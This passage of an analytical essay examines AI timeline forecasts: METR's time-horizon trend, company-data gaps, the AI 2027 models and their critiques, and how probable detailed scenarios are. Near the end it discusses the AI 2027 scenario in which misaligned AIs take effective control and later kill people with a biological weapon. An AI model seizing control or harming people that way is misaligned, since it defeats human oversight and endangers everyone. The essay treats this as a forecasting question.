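| METR leaves out failed human attempts | too short by 28% to 47% | under 10% |
| All human times are off by the usual gap between two skilled people | too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 | under 10% |
| The engineers lacked context | too long, by 5 to 18 times on METR's own code | none, if the error is equal at every length |
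| Specialists would save more time on long tasks | too long, especially for recent AIs | measured value too short |
| Instructions take up much of the time on short tasks | too long, especially for older AIs | measured value too long |
| METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers (untested) | too short, especially for recent AIs | measured value too long |

The slope also depends on what counts as success. METR requires the same 50% success rate from AI at every task length, although people also become less reliable on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human engineers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period, and AI would match people at every task length in roughly 2026 or 2027. This is the largest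 proposed change to the slope, and it makes the dates earlier. The result also relies heavily on how often METR's engineers failed, and Kwa says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

The slope on METR's tasks could be accurate and still be wrong for a company's work. METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or AIs. A single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and the setting doesn't change while the AI works. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task is novel or limits the resources available. Witkin points out that none of the AIs in their paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks this should have been the headline result. It describes models from early 2025 and before, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large the gap is now.

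Horizons also vary with the kind of task. According to Kwa's note for METR, horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the AIs see poorly. Kwa also couldn't explain why, on a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether an AI could do it, although price should be a fair guide to the hours involved.

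Even in software, passing a test doesn't mean the work is acceptable. SWE-bench uses automatic tests to score an AI's corrections to real programs. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* notes METR's finding that many of the changes that pass would not be good enough to merge into the project. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress has recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy to train AI on them, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

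METR tried to measure more of that other work in its November 2026 update. In its title, Kinniment and colleagues describe abilities relevant to AI research as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". They added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and the exponential growth continued on some abilities. The results were weaker where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked AIs to design new tests of AI. METR's own researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kinds of task and said the results didn't surprise him.

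Designing a good test of AI is close to what the AI Futures Project means by research taste. The update is therefore a reason to trust the graph more for dating an Automated Coder than for dating a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also needs that taste. But a count of zero useful designs can't show how soon the first useful one will come. An AI's proposals could improve for a year without any being good enough, then begin to pass within a few months. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* makes the same point about research ideas, where ability may build up before anyone notices it in daily use.

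The graph can also understate what AI can do. Cotra mentions AI agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large game to run on a different system, all of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but they went well beyond what the agents' measured horizons of hours would suggest. These projects had very clear specifications, which are common for compilers but rare for most jobs, so METR's hours could understate or overstate the hours of real work AI can do, depending on the job.

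### Company data and the 33-fold gap

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the largest gap between the graph and real work. Naam took figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs on work inside the companies, and compared them with the horizons that METR's trend would imply for the same models. At 80% reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

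The horizons on the benchmark side of this comparison are conversions from ECI scores, based on how the two measures have moved together in the past, not measurements by METR. Naam also made a second comparison, using the best AI available on 1 September 2026 instead of matching the models. It put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR had called its tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours, and 26.7 hours is well above that limit.

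One objection from Naam's critics concerns the conversion. It is reasonable, but an error in the conversion would have to be enormous to produce a 33-fold gap on its own.

Another objection is that METR removes tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, whereas real work includes requests that nobody could carry out. Suppose 15% of a company's requests are impossible. An AI must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests. For the invented AI with a one-hour horizon, that cuts the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to about two and a half. If 20% of the requests were impossible, the AI would have no 80% horizon, however able it was. An employer can reasonably reply that people at work get impossible requests too, and that recognising them is part of the job. A fair comparison would then need to include how often the company's staff succeed on the same requests.

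The two sides may also be counting different people's hours. METR's times come from people new to the project. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it, which could explain much of the gap if the companies count the time their own engineers would need. Dividing 33 by those factors leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times. This wouldn't make the graph right for a company deciding what to delegate, because the company would otherwise use one of its own engineers.

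Naam's choice of 80% makes the comparison harder to interpret. An 80% success rate is closer than 50% to the reliability employers need, but METR measures the 80% horizon less well. Kwa calls it "kind of an afterthought" and explains that the curve has too few adjustable parameters to fit the top and the middle separately. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten.

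A gap that stayed at 33-fold would delay the dates without changing the slope. It equals five doublings, which would take about 18 months at the recent rate of 3.6 months each, or almost three years at seven months each. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. If that continued, it would undermine the dates far more than a fixed gap would. But at the recent rate, METR's trend implies only a little more than one doubling in four months. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and an internal measure would have to be considerably more precise than that to show whether the gap is growing from one company's data over one summer.

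So Naam has good evidence that an hour on METR's graph isn't an hour of dependable work at OpenAI or Google, but much weaker evidence about how quickly the dependable work is growing.

His figures also leave out Anthropic, which some critics think is far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, but it gave METR access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

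This is closer to what a forecast of automated research depends on than any time horizon. Kwa's note explains that to turn a horizon into a speed-up, a forecaster also needs to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. An AI that reliably handles only 12-minute jobs could still save a researcher a lot of time if there are many such jobs and the answers are quick to check. So Naam's short horizons and METR's doubled pace can both be right.

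METR's evidence also has weaknesses. The doubling is in how fast ECI scores rise, and Lewis's doubts about equal units apply to ECI as much as to time horizons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of internal data that OpenAI has, which would let outsiders compare the three companies on real work.

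## How the assumed curve and the chosen threshold set the date

A forecaster who accepts every point on METR's graph still has to decide how the line continues after the last point and how high it must rise before the predicted event happens. In the model behind *AI 2027*, these two choices affected the date far more than the level the line had already reached.

### The April 2025 model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. By their definition, a company has one when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. They built two models and ran both with their own estimates. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch supplied separate estimates for the second model.

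The first model extends METR's trend from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes, to the horizon each forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work. Eli Lifland chose 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real company work timed against the best engineers, but chose a far longer horizon on METR's tasks to allow for their limitations.

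Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a first doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the more recent 3.5. They divided their probability among three curves. Lifland gave 45% to a plain exponential, 45% to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a curve on which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's split was 50%, 40% and 10%. They added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

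Finally, the forecasts account for the help that AI gives to AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. As AI approaches the level of a superhuman coder, it speeds up the algorithmic half. Lifland expected algorithms to be improving 8.5 times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrives, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. Growth in computing power gets no boost, so Lifland's figure means that AI as a whole progresses 4.75 times as fast. This speed-up applies whichever curve the forecaster picks, so even the "exponential" curve bends upward when plotted against calendar time.

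A computer program picks a value for each uncertain quantity from its range, works out the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of these dates is the forecast. Lifland's median from the first model was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

He put more weight on the second model, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks also made by METR. The forecaster estimates when AI will match the best human on about eight hours of this work, then adds the time needed to gain the abilities that AI would still lack. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

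| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Enough speed at a low enough cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything nobody thought of | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months and FutureSearch's to 74.6. The two forecasts differ most over feedback. RE-Bench lets whoever is doing a task check the score at any time, and AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so 3.4 times. An AI that makes progress by constant checking could struggle on a job with no score to check. FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* argues that an AI can do very well on controlled tasks like RE-Bench's, which take about 500 lines of code, and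 still be far from a superhuman coder.

The second model gave a median of December 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. After the forecasters allowed for everything the models left out, their medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

### Why the superexponential curve dominates the result

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so that the second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. The first $n$ doublings then take

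$$4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)^2 + \dots + 4(0.9)^{n-1} = 40\,(1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}.$$

As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit within that time, so the time horizon becomes infinite at 40 months. The next table starts from a horizon of 12 hours.

| Threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4 months | Each doubling 10% longer |
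|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 13 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 22 months | 30 months | 41 months |
| 200,000 hours (100 working years) | 31 months | 56 months | 112 months |
| Infinite | 40 months | never | never |

The shape of the curve hardly affects the date when the threshold is one working month, but when it is 100 working years, the shapes give dates almost seven years apart. Raising the threshold from one working year to 100 adds more than two years on the plain exponential but only nine months on the superexponential curve. A forecaster who chooses the superexponential curve has therefore almost chosen the date as well, even if they are very unsure of the threshold.

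Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds show the same effect. Lifland's is 10 years, which is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's month and a half. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else is adjusted, the plain exponential reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 45 months and Lifland's in 73. The superexponential curve reaches them in 29 and 37 months.

The date on that curve depends on how quickly the doublings shorten. In the example above, the 100-year threshold is 41 months away if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and 24 months away if each is 15% shorter. Lifland and Jurkovic used 10% in every superexponential run.

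### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the computational physicist titotal went through the model's code as well as its text, and thought the model's structure was as poorly supported as its numbers.

One complaint was that the starting horizon barely affects the forecast date. The curve becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, whatever the starting horizon, and the formula gives complex numbers for later dates. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the superexponential date would still fall before the end of 2029. A Reddit user reran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

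titotal also found the reasons for the curve weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is easier than going from one day to two. There are 4.4 doublings between a working day and a working month, so under the 10% rule the later step has to take about 63% as long as the earlier one. Nobody had measured this. titotal suspected the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples, and the internet has far more examples of short jobs than of year-long ones. The recent speed-up in METR's data was little help, since it could equally be a one-time gain or the start of a faster plain exponential. A further argument, that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training, pointed the wrong way: it would make recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove it.

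The text and the code did not always match. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best human, but the simulation instead used a range of dates that each forecaster typed in. The fit also relied on a guess at the highest possible score. When titotal estimated that ceiling from the data, the curve had already almost levelled off, which implied that AI would never match the best human. titotal did not believe this either, and offered it to show that you can't tell where an S-curve will top out from its early part.

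When run backwards, the model also implied that AI was progressing 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up work on algorithms by 3% to 30%.

*AI 2027* also included a misdrawn graph, which showed a curve rising through METR's data to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Alexander later plotted new AI models against this curve as weak evidence for their forecast. titotal found that neither of the two forecasting models had produced it. In the caption, each doubling got 15% easier instead of 10%. The graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve look like a better fit.

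### What the authors conceded and what they defended

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, is the fullest answer. It rejects most of the criticisms but admits several mistakes, most importantly in the speed-up from AI research.

Lifland had assumed that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast at the start, rising to 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. He had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains alone, 0.1 and 7.5, and add the 1 back, which gives 1.87. The code therefore greatly overstated how much AI would speed up research at the halfway point. Correcting this made the median date about nine months later and removed most of the mismatch with the past.

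The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The corrections, including a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median in the first model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Much of the delay came from a change Lifland had made in May 2025, after hearing from Johnson, to allow for diminishing returns as research gets harder.

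The AI Futures Project agreed that its graph should have used a curve from the model. It had since found another bug, which shortened the time for each doubling of the horizon's logarithm rather than of the horizon itself. It added that the published curve had predicted longer horizons for 2025 than the model did, so comparing new AI systems with the model's forecast would have made the project's case look stronger.

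Its answer to the nanosecond test is that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the doubling time on a superexponential curve depends on how capable the AI is. If the doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the one that started four doublings earlier, at about a minute, took 6.9 months. Starting from a minute, the curve then reaches infinity in 69 months, rather than the 45 it would take if the first doubling were still 4.5 months.

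This is a good reply to the test, but the forecast then depends on knowing the doubling time at today's horizon. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time for recent models at 89 or 131 days, depending on the starting year. If the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, those two estimates give dates 14 months apart.

The authors still support the superexponential curve itself, and now think they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument, which Kwa and colleagues had also made, is that an AI able to do coding tasks of any length at least as reliably as the threshold requires would have an infinite time horizon. A plain exponential never becomes infinite, so if anyone builds such an AI, the trend must at some point rise faster than exponentially.

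The two sides partly mean different things by a long task. To titotal, an infinite horizon sounds like the ability to do something that would take a person forever. The AI Futures Project means only that the AI keeps up with people at every task length. Human coders running 100 times faster than normal could make 100 attempts at a task in the time one person normally makes one. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, and the coders could tell when they had succeeded, they would complete the task 87% of the time. They would therefore meet the 80% threshold at any task length where a single attempt has at least a 2% chance.

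The argument is sound about where the line would end up, but it can't show where the bend begins. The line could stay straight until the horizon is several years and then turn upward, when an AI might already have passed Jurkovic's threshold. Lifland estimated where the bend begins from his sense of his own coding work. He thought long projects repeatedly use the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that acquires them should improve at tasks of many lengths at once. He compared the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks, and estimated that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. When he compared weeks with years, he got about 30%. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and METR's January 2026 tasks are too short to settle whether his intuition or titotal's is better.

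titotal was most worried about people who base life decisions on "shoddy toy models", and advised plans that would hold up however AI turns out. The AI Futures Project replied, as a subjective Bayesian would, that people already act on some such forecast, for example when they decide whether to go to law school. In its words, "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Publishing the code did let outsiders find a nine-month error, which nobody could have done with an unexplained hunch. But the simulation also made hunches look like measurements. The 10% and the 10 years were both judgements, and only in December 2025 did the authors add a disclaimer saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

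### Several curves through the same points

METR's data can't settle which shape is right either. titotal fitted two curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The *AI 2027* team liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog.

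Moss tested the point more formally in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using METR's January 2026 data. He estimated the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI together, then tried four shapes for how ability grows: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons), two curves that accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The table gives his average dates for reaching two thresholds at 50% reliability.

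| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law (accelerating here) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The dates from the curves that keep rising differ by ten months at the lower threshold and by 31 months at the higher one. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, but the data had no effect on that date, and the fit returned whatever date he had assumed.

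Kwa objected that Moss had used only recent models, and that the data going back to GPT-2 should favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss repeated the analysis with all the models, and the fits were still about equally good. The extra years of data did little to distinguish the curves because the trend has a kink in 2024 that none of his smooth curves follows well.

A rough calculation shows how two curves can fit the same past data and still give different dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, and GPT-3, released in mid-2020, had one of about two seconds. A plain exponential with a seven-month doubling time, traced back from 15 minutes, passes two seconds around the end of 2019. The superexponential curve with a 4.5-month first doubling passes it in mid-2019. Both dates are reasonably close to GPT-3's release, given how noisy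 the data are. But the superexponential curve reaches infinity by the end of 2028, while the plain one doesn't reach Lifland's 10 years until 2034.

### Whether the rest of the work can keep up

The speed-up from AI research is open to a different objection. The software engineer Steve Newman set it out in 2025 in the essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Amdahl's law comes from computing, where it gives the benefit of making one part of a job faster. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

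$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Suppose coding takes up 60% of a research project and AI makes it 30 times faster. The project then goes only 2.4 times as fast, and even instant coding would raise this only to 2.5, because the other 40%, such as deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish, still takes as long as before. For a hundredfold speed-up, no more than 1% of the work can stay at the old pace. Newman argues that the enormous speed-ups in *AI 2027* need almost every part of AI research to get faster, so a single overlooked activity could prevent them.

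Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for bottlenecks. They guessed, for instance, that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might make algorithms improve only 15% faster, because the researchers would still be short of computing power. But Lifland's figure of 8.5 for a superhuman coder is hard to reach under a strict version of the law, since no more than 12% of the work could stay at its old pace. A defender can answer that the mix of work would change, because a company with almost free coding would choose projects that need a lot of code and few large experiments.

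Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the strict version of the law. It has 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the model that replaced the one behind *AI 2027*, and doesn't use time horizons. In the model, computing power contributes to research directly and raises the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumed that this share was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which makes research labour between 1.33 and 2 times as productive. The share rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100%. The median date for automating 99% of the work was mid-2032.

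So bottlenecks of this kind need not delay automated research by decades, provided the share of research that AI automates keeps rising with effective compute. Someone persuaded by Newman would question that assumption, because the last few percent might be a different kind of work. Kwa can't check the assumption against the past, since AI automated hardly any research before 2025. He built the model in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

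### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both of its earlier models with one that forecasts the Automated Coder instead of the superhuman coder. The forecaster still chooses a time horizon as the threshold, but the model plots horizons against effective compute instead of calendar time. It calculates how much effective compute the threshold requires, then simulates how fast effective compute will grow based on an AI company's chips, its staff and the help it gets from AI. If investment slows, the forecast date moves later even though the horizon curve stays the same.

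After the Automated Coder, the model tracks research taste until AI can replace every human researcher, then estimates how quickly such an AI could improve itself. This estimate also depends on whether doublings get shorter. In the *AI 2027* model, once AI had taken over research, each doubling of its speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, on Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only better research taste drives progress. Doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

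With its middle settings and a superexponential curve, the first model put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added one year, and counting the computing power that experiments use added another. Various revised estimates accounted for the rest. Nearly all of the delay came from changing the model and its assumptions, and only about seven months came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the authors had expected.

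The rebuilt model still depends on the shape of the curve. Kwa warned in his January 2026 note for METR that changing one parameter, how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. He accepts the argument that horizons will eventually grow superexponentially, but says there is little data on how strongly. Kokotajlo had tried a plain exponential with his other settings unchanged, which moved his date five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months as well brought it back to 2030.

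The threshold was almost as uncertain. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether it would need a 100-year horizon. The two are 10.2 doublings apart, or 41 months on a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time. Better measurement might not help, because it isn't clear what a very long horizon means. METR points out that people working on a three-year project talk to managers and colleagues all the time, while METR's tasks involve nobody else. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do the whole project alone, or only with as much guidance as a person gets.

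In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three years to one, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* attributes to the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months on a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time. In the same update he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of the measured horizons of new models, including Opus 4.6. The same model therefore moved his date twice, through a steeper trend line and a lower threshold. This can be legitimate, since people who use a model learn things that its benchmark score doesn't measure. But when the threshold is partly based on an impression, a forecaster excited by a new release can bring the date forward without any change in the trend.

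### From task length to coding speed and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. It now prefers the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The group extrapolates the uplift minus one, so a rise from 1.1 to 1.2 counts as a doubling of AI's contribution.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19. In the simple version of the calculation, that takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the threshold were 32, the median in the full model, the date would be less than four months later. This low sensitivity to the threshold is the main advantage of using uplift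 over time horizons, where plausible thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

However, uplift is much harder to measure. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04, the gain must double 8.9 times to reach the threshold, which moves the date to the spring of 2030.

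The growth rate rests partly on surveys of Anthropic staff, whose estimates of the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, the gain over 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project adjusted this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model for its date. It also thinks employees probably overestimate the speed-up. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly because colleagues he respects thought progress was slower.

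A reader of the update raised the more basic problem that a company may still need every one of its engineers after AI speeds them up 20-fold. Under Amdahl's law, AI that did 95% of the coding could make the team 20 times as productive, but nothing would get finished if nobody did the other 5%. The Automated Coder threshold is met only if the company would rather lose all its engineers than lose its AI, so the AI must be able to work alone. The full model handles this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, an assumption Kwa left out of his model.

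The other new anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue (its latest month's revenue times twelve) has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project extends this relationship to guess how much a company would be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices, profit margins, and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The group expects revenue growth to slow from the recent tenfold a year, and assumed five- to sevenfold a year.

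### Whether the anchors are independent evidence

Time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently" and became slightly more confident in his forecast. He says he guessed the inputs without first working out what dates they would produce.

The three methods have different weaknesses. A mistake in METR's figures for how long tasks take people has no direct effect on revenue, and a price war between AI companies wouldn't change a time horizon. If the time-horizon threshold had been wrong by a factor of 1,000, the other two methods could have given very different dates. The agreement among the three methods is some evidence against such a mistake.

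But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, with expectations already in mind. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift numbers. The methods also share most of their calculations. Each one determines only how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs, and the same simulation then turns that amount into a date. If the simulation's assumptions about chips, staff or the help that AI gives to research are too optimistic, all three dates will be too early.

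Suppose each method has a typical error of two years. If the errors are independent, averaging the three dates cuts the error to about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it only to about 1.9 years, so the second and third methods improve the estimate very little.

Kwa's simpler model is also only partly independent of the others. He based its inputs on educated guesses from other forecasting models and from people he asked, and its assumed growth in computing power after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Model's. A slowdown in that growth would affect all of these forecasts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that time horizons grow in proportion to computing power. If so, and if OpenAI's computing power grows as the company projects, one-month horizons at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

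In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he would most like to extrapolate from high-quality studies of coding uplift, one every six months, going back several years. Such studies would replace the staff surveys and his own guess at the current uplift, but a forecaster would still have to assume a curve and a threshold to get a date.

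## How probable a detailed scenario is, and how readers take it

Every event that a scenario adds to its forecast date lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. If the events are $A_1$ to $A_n$, in order, the probability that all of them happen is

$$P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1}).$$

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the chance of one event if all the earlier ones have happened. A writer who is 80% sure of each of ten steps, given the steps before it, should be about 11% sure that all ten will happen.

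| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A writer can think each of 20 steps likely, be right about that, and still produce a story that will almost certainly not happen.

### One path and its family

The team's own figures give a rough upper limit for the probability of the catastrophic ending of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, so he gave less than a 50% chance to AGI by the end of 2027. The AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of ending up with the goals they have in the scenario. Lifland told AXRP that many of the team were close to 50% on whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human ones, would kill everyone. He now puts it lower, because keeping people alive would use very few of such an AI's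 resources. If these three judgements are independent, the chance of all three is at most $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 5%. Including the Chinese theft, the vote to carry on, the biological weapon and the year 2030 would lower it further.

Lifland doesn't strongly defend the story's details. In it, the AI has effective control by the end of 2027 and waits until 2030 to kill people with a biological weapon. He says the team had no strong view about how long the AI would wait, and the weapon was just one mechanism they picked. They were more confident of the general claim that people would lose control once misaligned AIs were running everything and everyone deferred to them.

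That claim covers many possible futures, in which the AIs might have other goals, take over in other years and use other methods. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these futures. A thousand of them with a 0.03% chance each add up to 30%. So we can infer almost nothing about how likely the general claim is from a 5% limit on one ending, and the improbability of the exact story isn't enough reason to reject it. The true history of the last five years, written in advance with as many names and dates, would have looked just as improbable.

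It matters who decides which scenarios belong to the family, and when. A writer who decides after the event can make almost any story look roughly right. If "AI takes over research within a year of automating coding, and people then lose control" turns out false, the writer can fall back on "AI becomes powerful and something goes badly wrong", which would be hard to refute in any future.

Exact dates are also difficult because a writer can't simply give each event its median date. In the same interview, Lifland's median was about 2032 for an Automated Coder and about 2035 for AGI, defined as AI better than top human experts at practically every cognitive task. But his median for the time between the two was only a year and a quarter.

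This happens when waits have some chance of being very long. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of coming in one year and a 40% chance of coming in 11, and a second event follows it after a wait with the same odds. The first event's median date is one year away. The second event has a 36% chance of coming in 2 years, a 48% chance of coming in 12 and a 16% chance of coming in 22, so its median date is 12 years away. A story that used the two medians would put the events 11 years apart, although the most likely gap between them is one year.

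### Why detail persuades

Readers don't usually multiply the probabilities of a story's details, and added detail can make the story seem more likely to them. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. 58% of the students chose the second, which can't be more probable because every man who fits it also fits the first. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. The error depended heavily on the link between age and heart attacks, which made the two facts seem to fit together.

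They then tested forecasts, asking 245 students in April 1982 about events in 1983. In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. For each question, one group estimated the chance of an event and another estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric mean of the answers.

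| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

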